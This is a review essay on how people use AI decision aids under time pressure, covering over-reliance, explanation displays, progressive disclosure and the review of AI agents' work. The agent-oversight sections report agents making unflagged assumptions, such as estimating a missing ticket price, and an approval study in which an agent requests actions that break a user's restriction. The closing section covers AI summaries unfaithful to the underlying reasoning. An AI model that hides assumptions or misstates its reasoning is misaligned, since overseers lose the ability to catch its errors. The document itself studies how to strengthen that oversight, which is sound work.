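The hurried operator does best by accepting almost all the aid's advice, and then does no better than the aid alone. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting right advice, the same loss of sensitivity cuts the share of right advice worth accepting from 52% to 17%, and the operator does best by rejecting nearly all advice.

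In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They depended on the aid more when they had less time, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes similar earlier work by Rice and Keller, in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. The follow-up experiment suggests that time pressure helps in this way only when the target is hard to find, because that is when people lose least by relying on the aid instead of their own judgement.

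### Shorter time limits

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether a more detailed display reduces the effects of a short deadline. Participants in the vehicle task had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the aid's advice. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe the loss of accuracy as people catching fewer of the aid's errors.

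More detail improved accuracy, but it did not reduce the accuracy lost under the shorter time limit. For example, the shorter limit might lower accuracy by six points with either display, from 80% to 74% with a basic one and from 85% to 79% with a detailed one. In the earlier vehicle experiment with confidence labels, correct decisions took 10 to 12 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit probably cut many decisions short.

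A deadline can also limit how long operators see the evidence. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 online participants decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw a one-word verdict from a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers told participants so.

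| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answers changed | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy after wrong advice | 44% | 45% | 31% |

The first row follows from the averages in the paper. When people answered alone, they scored almost five points lower with two seconds of viewing time than with ten. When they had the system's verdict, the drop was only about two points. The one-word verdict therefore made up for much of the lost viewing time.

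People changed their answers more often after seeing the faces for two seconds than for ten. Their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so they disagreed with the system more often. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that they gave way in about half of their disagreements at either duration, so time pressure may not have made them more deferential.

The more worrying differences in the last row could easily be due to chance, because Hua and colleagues included only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time. Wrong advice did the most harm when people were unsure. Participants switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of cases where they had first been guessing, compared with 7% where they had felt certain.

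Participants could take as long as they liked to answer after the photographs disappeared. The experiment therefore shows what happens when operators have too little time to look at the evidence, but not when they have too little time to think or read.

### Seeing the advice before or after looking

A decision aid doesn't always make up for a short deadline. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020), Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit hurt performance with or without an aid, but when the advice came afterwards, it hurt only those working without one.

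Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, although it had in the target-detection studies. People with an aid also mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they were still misjudging when to follow its advice.

The difference may arise because people who see the advice first look less carefully. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search experiment in which participants searched less of the image when they were in a hurry and had an aid. People who inspect the image first have some evidence of their own to weigh against the advice.

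A small experiment with an even shorter time limit supports the same conclusion. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people in a virtual-reality drone task had 2.5 seconds to decide whether an object was a target. A red or blue marker showed the AI's answer without giving reasons. When that answer was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time if the AI was fast and 61.1% if it was slower.

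Baker and colleagues think the delay gave people time to form their own impression. The slower aid was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of delay from that of accuracy. But people would probably follow a more accurate aid more readily, which would have made its errors more harmful rather than less.

### Which kind of help suits a deadline

Asking operators for their own answer first takes time, so the benefit has to be weighed against the delay. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants acted as doctors and prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%.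 It also gave a one-line reason that participants could check against the rules, such as an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation.

Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and the reason for it right away. Others had to answer before seeing these and could then change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two kinds of help and no help, and a fourth had no AI. A timer put pressure on participants by counting down from 60 seconds for each puzzle and turning red at zero, but they could keep working after that.

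In the first experiment, 159 people worked for four five-minute periods, alternately with and without the timer. Those who saw the advice immediately followed 51% of the inferior or wrong recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. After a period with the timer, people kept working faster when it was gone. Practice may explain some of the faster pace, but if people had formed a habit of rushing, operators could carry that habit from a busy period into a quiet one.

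The second experiment avoided this problem because each of its 316 participants had a timer either throughout or not at all. Each cell in the table gives the result without the timer, then with it. The score counts an inferior medicine as half right.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice at once | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
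| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without the timer, the three kinds of help did not differ significantly on any of these measures. With the timer, people who saw the advice at once were 14 seconds faster than those who answered before seeing it, but they followed more bad recommendations. The two groups scored about the same, because relying on the AI also helped the faster group when it was right.

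The better choice depends on what the operator could do with those 14 seconds. At these average speeds, a person who saw the advice at once would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score 21.7 points, while a person who answered first would finish about 22 and score 16.6. Showing the advice at once is better for clearing a long queue when errors do little harm. If there is only one patient and the spare seconds have no other use, answering first makes more sense.

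Swaroop and colleagues always showed the recommendation and explanation together, so their experiments can't show how much each contributed. They propose testing recommendations without explanations under time pressure.

### People who over-rely

Some people followed bad recommendations much more than others, and they tended to keep doing so. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by their rate of over-reliance. In the second experiment, a participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without the timer.

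People who over-relied less on the AI were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without AI. Under time pressure, people who over-relied more also did better than people without AI, but not better than the AI alone. The gap between the two groups is partly a matter of definition, since over-relying means copying the AI's mistakes, which lowers a person's score. The researchers therefore also grouped people by their behaviour in the first half, compared their scores in the second half, and found much the same pattern.

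Over-reliers and other participants seemed to benefit from different kinds of help. On hard puzzles with the timer running, over-reliers in the mixture group scored about 55% when they saw the advice at once and 70% when they had to answer first. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster when they saw the advice at once. An aid could therefore require only over-reliers to answer first, and only on hard cases. But this was an exploratory analysis of a small part of the sample, and the researchers did not test an aid that adapts in this way.

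Personality questions did not reliably identify over-reliers beforehand, so an employer would have to observe how people respond to wrong advice. The paper also reports that over-reliers answered faster. The correlations it gives, −0.04 and −0.02, are too small to be significant in groups of this size, so at least some of those figures must be wrong.

### When time pressure does not increase reliance

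Less time can also make people follow advice less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Giving people less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the AI, while giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect.

A deadline may make people stay with whatever answer they already have, which would explain these results. That answer may be the aid's if its recommendation is there from the start. People who have already committed to their own answer need time to be persuaded to abandon it. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

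Time pressure may also change how far people move towards the advice without changing how often they accept a clear error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

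The researchers counted a switch as harmful when an expert's estimate without the AI was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, but the final estimate was on the wrong side, as was the AI's. This happened in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, and no more often under time pressure. But when time was short, the experts relied on the AI more and made larger errors after harmful switches.

A simple model shows how this can happen. If $I$ is the expert's own estimate, $A$ is the AI's and $w$ is the weight the expert gives to the AI, the final estimate is

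$$F = (1-w)I + wA$$

If the expert's estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4 produces a final estimate of 28%, and a weight of 0.6 produces 32%. Both are on the wrong side of the threshold, so each counts as a harmful switch, but 32% is further from the truth if the expert was right. Counting only whether advice was accepted or rejected would miss this difference.

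The 7% is roughly 40 cases, so a modest increase in frequency under time pressure could also have gone unnoticed. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. Overall, the AI improved the experts' estimates and reduced the effects of time pressure.

Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack, with or without AI advice. They report no effect of time pressure on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions with 4 seconds than with 15 (70.8 versus 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100). The paper doesn't report how often participants followed right and wrong advice, so the attack totals could hide changes in over-reliance.

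### Other demands on attention

Even without a deadline, an operator may have no attention to spare for an explanation. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, using a demanding task with 126 online participants. Each person steered a ship among six others and had to work out which one was hunting or shadowing them, which meant remembering how all six had moved in response to each turn. Earlier participants without help had been right only about half the time.

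In a study by Patton and colleagues, an aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile, and half of the participants also saw a written statement of why. The highlight made people faster and more accurate, but the statement added little. The researchers suggest that people doing a difficult task may not attend to written explanations, because reading competes with watching the evidence. They did not test an easier version of the task, so the statement might have helped just as little when people had less to do.

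*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people's ability to use information about how an aid works may depend on how well they control their attention. Extra detail could therefore help operators on average but give some of them no benefit.

### Pressure to perform

Higher stakes can lead people to check more, but an explanation may undo this. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants in a version of the vehicle task could pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator. When a wrong decision cost more, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. When they were shown more of the aid's workings, they checked less, their decisions were no more accurate, and they no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions.

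Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared financial pressure with time pressure. They had 302 online participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice, half of which was wrong. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another also saw highlighted words, and a third also saw a written explanation. ChatGPT wrote each explanation to support the AI's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong.

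Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, each correct answer earned 50 cents.
- Under payment pressure, each wrong answer also cost 80 cents.
- Under time pressure, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. The time limit made them answer in about 20 seconds, compared with 30 in the baseline condition, and they became slightly less accurate even though they had about ten seconds to spare.

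Written explanations helped most in the baseline condition, which had no added pressure. There, people who had them were better at switching to correct advice and at keeping correct answers when the advice was wrong. Both kinds of pressure weakened these gains. With the time limit, people who saw either form of explanation got worse at switching to correct advice and at keeping correct answers.

The paper attributes this to heavier reliance on the AI, and some participants said they had simply gone along with it. But people who rely more on an AI should switch to its right answers more often. Since both measures fell, it seems more likely that people no longer had time to use the explanation to tell good advice from bad. Time pressure had a statistically significant effect on accuracy but not on either measure of reliance, so the detailed pattern may be partly due to chance.

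This experiment comes closest to a full test of short cues and written reasoning under a deadline, but it had no group that saw the text without a verdict. None of these experiments compared a cue alone, text alone and both together under different time limits, so it is still unclear how much time operators need before adding text to a cue does more good than harm.

### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

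Real operators under severe time pressure don't necessarily follow a short cue. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of alerts for dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical services. A machine-learning model analysed calls and updated its estimate of the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers who acted on an alert were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

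The alert gave no reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out in discussing the system. The main analysis covered calls in which the model suspected a cardiac arrest that a national register later confirmed.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
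| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The trial was designed to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these cases without seeing an alert, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in recognition to a gain of almost seven points.

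The model raised its alerts about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrests, but dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised the arrests no faster than those who did not. The dispatchers who saw them seem to have kept questioning the caller until they were satisfied, instead of acting on the alert.

The dispatchers had good reason to be cautious, because 82% of the alerts were false. But a false alert was much less serious than a missed cardiac arrest. According to Blomberg and colleagues, if dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional cardiac arrest recognized, and would have raised total urgent dispatches by 2.7%.

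A short reason for each alert, such as the caller's words that triggered it, might have helped dispatchers pick out the true alerts, but it might also have distracted them from the call. The trial tested neither possibility. It does show that a conspicuous cue is not enough to make experienced operators act faster, even under time pressure.

### European aviation guidance

Air traffic controllers also have to make urgent decisions while monitoring other traffic. According to *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable and relevant information" about how an AI system reaches its results. The definition does not specify how detailed an explanation must be or when it must appear, but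 an explanation that arrives after a controller has had to act is hardly relevant to that decision.

EASA's guidance on machine learning also groups systems by level. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with them as a team, and level 3 systems act more independently (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*). The guidance that applies to a system depends on its level and who will use it. An aid that predicts the effect of a controller's proposed instruction would probably be level 1.

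Theis and colleagues reviewed 48 articles on what people need to know about AI systems and concluded that this depends on the situation, the person's expertise and how much attention they can spare. An air traffic controller with two aircraft on converging paths, for example, might need to see the recommended turn and the predicted distance between the aircraft immediately, but could leave the full reasoning until the aircraft are safely apart.

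## Displays that join a summary to the full record

Designers use the term "progressive disclosure" for displays that show a summary first and more detail when the user asks for it. For example, an air traffic controller might see the recommended turn at once and open the full reasoning later.

Designers first used the idea to hide controls. The Xerox Star, an office computer of the early 1980s, listed the settings of an on-screen object in panels called property sheets. According to GUIdebook's *The Xerox Star*, people usually didn't need these settings, so the computer showed them only on request and kept some hidden even then. Early word processors also hid advanced functions from beginners, who made fewer mistakes and learned the program more effectively as a result. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Nielsen compares the approach to a workshop with everyday tools on the bench and specialist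 ones in labelled drawers.

The comparison only partly applies to decision aids. Ignoring the advanced settings does little harm, but an operator who never opens the reasoning may miss the only sign that the advice is wrong. It is therefore a poor idea to decide whether an aid should hide a piece of information by how often people need it.

### Early use for AI explanations

Springer and Whittaker (2018) applied the idea to AI in *Progressive Disclosure*, which has the same short title as Nielsen's essay. They built the E-meter, a web page that estimated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed a single gauge for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating.

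In the first study, 74 online workers used both versions. They expected the coloured one to be more accurate, but afterwards they were evenly split over which they would use again and trusted the two about equally. Some found the colours distracting. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge thought it took the context of their writing into account, when in fact both versions added up the same scores for individual words.

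In the second study, six students saw the colours as they typed and six saw them only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student wanted to press the button again for more. This led Springer and Whittaker to propose, but not test, a display with several stages. The first press would show a sentence about how the rating works, the second the few words that mattered most, and the third more words. Further presses could reveal details of the data and the model.

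One of their reasons for starting with a simple display was that detail exposed apparent errors and lowered people's opinion of the E-meter. Sometimes the E-meter was right, as when students objected that it treated the word "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of the word to low mood. But it was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, and one worker noticed that it had marked "isolated", the most negative word in their text, as unimportant. Operators need to see mistakes like that, because hiding them may make people more comfortable with an aid without improving their decisions.

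### Amount of detail and order of delivery

Progressive disclosure changes when people see the detail, which is a separate choice from how much detail there is. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, varied the two independently in an experiment with 32 people. Participants read about the data behind an AI tool that recommended properties. The explanation was either summarized or detailed, and appeared either all at once or in stages.

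People who read the detailed account reported more trust and better understanding, and they rated the tool as fairer. They preferred the detailed account even though it took more mental effort. Delivering the explanation in stages did not effectively reduce that effort, but it made people feel that they had learned more. Similarly, the smartwatch display that hid its icons behind a button was no faster than the one that always showed them.

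Participants also wrote critiques of the tool. Anik (2026) reports on a project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, that the detailed account delivered in stages led to the best critiques and took about as much effort as a summary. The claim about effort conflicts with the abstract of the published paper, so the page is weak support for delivery in stages. The critiques were also about the tool in general, and nobody had to accept or reject a particular recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether either format helps operators catch wrong advice.

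### Checking an agent's finished work

People who supervise AI agents may have to check a long record of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this task, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses websites and runs code for the user. Its standard display lists every action, with screenshots and a summary of each group of actions.

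The first study showed how easily people miss errors in such a record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the six people noticed.

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge answers the agent had already produced. Clicking on any summary opened the relevant screenshots, and the full record was always available beside it.

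| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Short justification with clickable phrases | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Checklist of requirements and list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page. The checklist directs attention to whether the answer meets the request. But each summary came with its own three tasks, and the checklist's may have been easier.

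The third study made a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the full record alone and four with an improved display. Half of the answers were wrong. The improved display added a short summary, a checklist with ticks and crosses, and a list of the agent's assumptions. Clicking on an item took participants to the matching passage and screenshot. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

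| | Full record | Record with linked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the published averages. People caught the same number of errors with either display, and accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with only the full record. The linked summary helped people find errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they missed one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks were partly responsible.

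### A map of the agent's steps

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a more encouraging result. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. One display showed the final output and a checklist of completed steps. The other added a button that opened a graph of the agent's work. People could click a step in the graph to see its inputs, settings and outputs, and could run the step again.

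Participants judged the work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and in 7 of 23 without it. They answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly with the graph and 57% without it. Everyone who had the graph looked at it, whereas students in the vehicle task opened the extra detail on about 41% of missions.

All the tasks contained an error, though, so a display that merely made people more suspicious would also have raised the success rate. The differences between tasks suggest that the graph did more than that:

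| Error | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles sent to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| A list of non-fiction books never saved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old reviews not filtered out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| A fictional place treated as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph seemed to help most when the error changed the graph's shape, for example by leaving out a branch. It helped little with the fictional place, because the agent had carried out the right step but made a bad judgement within it.

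Accuracy also varied with how people used the material. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the graph were wrong in both of theirs. People who looked at both without comparing them were right in 4 of 8 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the original instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23. More careful people may have been more likely to compare sources, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a good reason to put the instructions next to the evidence instead of adding another separate panel.

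### Approving an agent's next action

An operator who has to approve an action before it happens usually sees only a short prompt, which may leave out what matters most. Suppose a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains raw invoice rows. To see the problem, the operator has to know both the restriction and where the file's contents came from.

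In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four displays for such decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each display. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests. Six were harmless, and six were unsafe because they would have broken the user's restriction.

| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
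| Conventional prompt | A short description of the next action |
| Action details | The exact action, including the file and recipient |
| Chronological log | The exact action, the user's restriction and all recorded steps in time order |
| Consequence display | The same facts as the log, arranged around a statement of what the action would do |

In the invoice example, the consequence display shows the exact wording of the restriction at the top. The file's history and the exact action awaiting approval appear below it. Just above the buttons, the operator sees a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The display highlights the steps behind this statement, and the operator can open them to check it. The display leaves the operator to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

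| | Conventional prompt | Action details | Chronological log | Consequence display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension accuracy | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
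| Sensitivity d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Bias c | −0.75 | −0.56 | −0.35 | −0.19 |

The last two rows apply the signal detection formulas to the average rates, counting approval of a harmless request as a hit. With more information, people got better at telling harmless requests from unsafe ones and became less inclined to approve either kind. Most of the written explanations discussed earlier had the opposite effect on bias. A likely reason is that those explanations gave arguments for the advice, whereas these displays showed people the user's restriction and a record to compare with it.

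Most of the improvement came from having the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the consequence display. The second difference is uncertain. After adjusting for task type and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

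The evidence that the consequence display saved time is slightly stronger. The display reduced the median time by about 5.4 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. Comprehension was also higher than with the log, but that difference could be due to chance. Compared with the log, the display probably made people a little faster and may have helped them catch more unsafe requests.

The statement did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. One sentence may be too short to show how data passed from one file to another and then to a third.

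People also refused more harmless requests as the displays became more detailed. Approvals of harmless requests fell only from 105 out of 120 with the log to 103 with the consequence display, which could easily be chance. But small differences add up when most requests are harmless. The table applies the same approval rates and median times to 1,000 requests, of which 50 are unsafe.

| | Conventional prompt | Chronological log | Consequence display |
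|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| Harmless actions refused | 79 | 119 | 135 |
| Reviewing time | 4.5 hours | 10.7 hours | 9.2 hours |

With the consequence display, operators would stop about 15 more unsafe actions than with the conventional prompt, but they would also refuse 55 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. This is worthwhile if an unsafe action could leak medical records, but probably not if somebody can undo the action in a minute.

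Approval rates in real use would probably be different, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and participants had good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when unsafe requests are rare. The experiment also did not test a tight deadline. An operator with 15 seconds could not read the consequence display at the pace of these volunteers, and it's unclear whether the statement alone would be enough.

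### Reasoning in steps

Other displays break up the reasoning itself. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student checked ten solutions in one of four formats, with no time limit. If they thought a solution was wrong, they had to identify the faulty step.

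The plain format showed the whole solution as text. The three interactive formats kept the problem and a list of its key numbers on the left, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. They showed the solution on the right as text, pseudo-code or a graph. In the text and graph formats, students pressed a button to show one step at a time.

| | Plain text | Interactive text | Pseudo-code | Graph |
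|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did better than plain text on the first two measures, by statistically significant margins. The differences in time between individual formats were not statistically significant. Magentic-UI had the reverse result, with people finding errors faster but not finding more of them.

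The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. The second row is better evidence, since students can't identify the faulty step through general suspicion alone. Zhou and colleagues also report identical overall test statistics for accuracy, fault-finding and time. At least two of the three are almost certainly misprints, although the separate comparisons with plain text do differ from one another.

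The experiment does not isolate the effect of revealing one step at a time. The pseudo-code did not hide later steps in this way, and it worked about as well as the other interactive formats. The colours and the list of key numbers may have mattered just as much, because they made it easier to compare each step with the problem. An operator's display could include both without hiding any steps.

School mathematics also suits this kind of checking unusually well. Students had all the facts they needed, and each mistake was in a particular step. But a recommendation to evacuate a building may depend on a judgement about risk that operators can't prove wrong by checking any single step.

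### Argument graphs

An argument graph shows which reasons support a conclusion and which count against it. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned a language model's reasoning into such graphs. Each box shows a few keywords, and people can hover over it to read the full statement. They can also open or close whole branches of the argument. The comparison display presented the same full statements in ordinary text, with headings and bullet points.

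The researchers tested the two formats with 204 online participants. Some solved logic puzzles in words, such as working out the order of seven objects. Others completed patterns of shapes. Everyone answered 15 questions, first alone and then after seeing the AI's reasoning, which led to a wrong answer in five cases. The AI gave no separate recommendation.

| Graph compared with text | Logic puzzles | Shape patterns |
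|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers followed | −14.4 points | No clear change |
| Right AI answers rejected | No clear change | +18.6 points |
| Wrong AI answers replaced with the right one | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Response time | No clear change | 28.2 s instead of 36.7 s |

The graph helped people detect errors on logic puzzles, though they liked it less and found it more work. With shape patterns, people were more satisfied with the graph but made worse decisions. Anyone who measured only speed and satisfaction would have chosen the wrong format for both tasks.

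On hard logic-puzzle questions, people with the graph followed wrong answers 20 points less often than people with text, but the format made no clear difference on easy questions. The benefit seemed concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking, although that comparison was exploratory.

The paper suggests that the graph made faulty reasoning about shapes seem more credible. If so, people would be expected mainly to follow more wrong answers, but the clearest change was that they rejected more right ones. A simpler explanation is that the graph made the reasoning harder to check. It turned shapes into words and arrows, which people had to match back to the picture. The written maze routes in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues had the same drawback.

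Participants rated progressive disclosure the most helpful of the graph's four main features, at 5.66 out of 7. But every graph in the experiment had it, so the rating doesn't show whether it improved decisions. The text version had everything open from the start, so the two formats differed in how much was visible at first as well as in how they looked.

### Asking for detail in conversation

Operators could also ask for detail in their own words instead of searching for it. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants, who all had some experience with AI or machine learning, reviewed 20 alerts after the event. The detection system was wrong about six of them.

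One group saw only the system's verdict. A second could also open a dashboard with separate panels showing which measurements had most influenced the verdict, how each measurement generally affected the system, and what would have changed the verdict. They could also see the effect of altering the measurements. A third group got the same kinds of information by asking a chatbot, which ran the analysis and described the result in a paragraph. The chatbot also suggested questions.

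| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but mostly by making people follow a system that was usually right. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. People with the chatbot scored about the same, and people with the dashboard scored slightly higher. People also became much worse at keeping a right answer when the system disagreed, and those with the chatbot kept it only 11% of the time.

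Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two almost equally (4.23 against 4.20). These ratings did not reveal the difference in self-reliance. However, the statistical tests compared all three groups at once, and each group had only about 19 people, so the difference between the dashboard and the chatbot is less certain than the difference between having explanations and not having them.

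Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made people less likely to inspect the evidence. With the dashboard, people had to read the values and charts themselves, which takes more work but gives them more chances to notice a measurement that doesn't fit the verdict. A chatbot could keep some of those chances by showing the measurements beside its answer, although the experiment did not test this.

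## When the summary and the reasoning do not match

A chatbot's paragraph about a cyberattack alert is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that actually produced the advice. A short cue based on that paragraph can lose even more of the analysis, so an operator who reads only the cue also needs it to summarise the paragraph accurately.

Suppose a supervisor in a parcel warehouse must decide whether to restart a conveyor belt after a jam. Four sensors check the belt for blockages. An AI aid shows "Safe, 90%", and one click opens this text: "Sensors 1, 2 and 4 clear. No signal from sensor 3. Assuming its section is clear too."

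The 90% may be correct on average. If the aid is right 95% of the time with four working sensors and 70% of the time with three, and one restart in five has one sensor not reporting, the aid is right 90% of the time overall. An aid that always displayed this average would pass a simple calibration test but would overstate the safety of this restart by 20 points.

Here the summary is at fault, and opening the text would correct it. The same cue could also appear for reasons that the text would not reveal:

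| What went wrong | What the full text contains | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The cue left out the silent sensor | The gap and the assumption that filled it | Reading the text |
| Software replaced the missing signal with "clear" before the model received it | Four clear sensors | The sensor log |
| The model followed the supervisor's own note, "probably nothing" | An argument based on the sensors | Running the aid again without the note |
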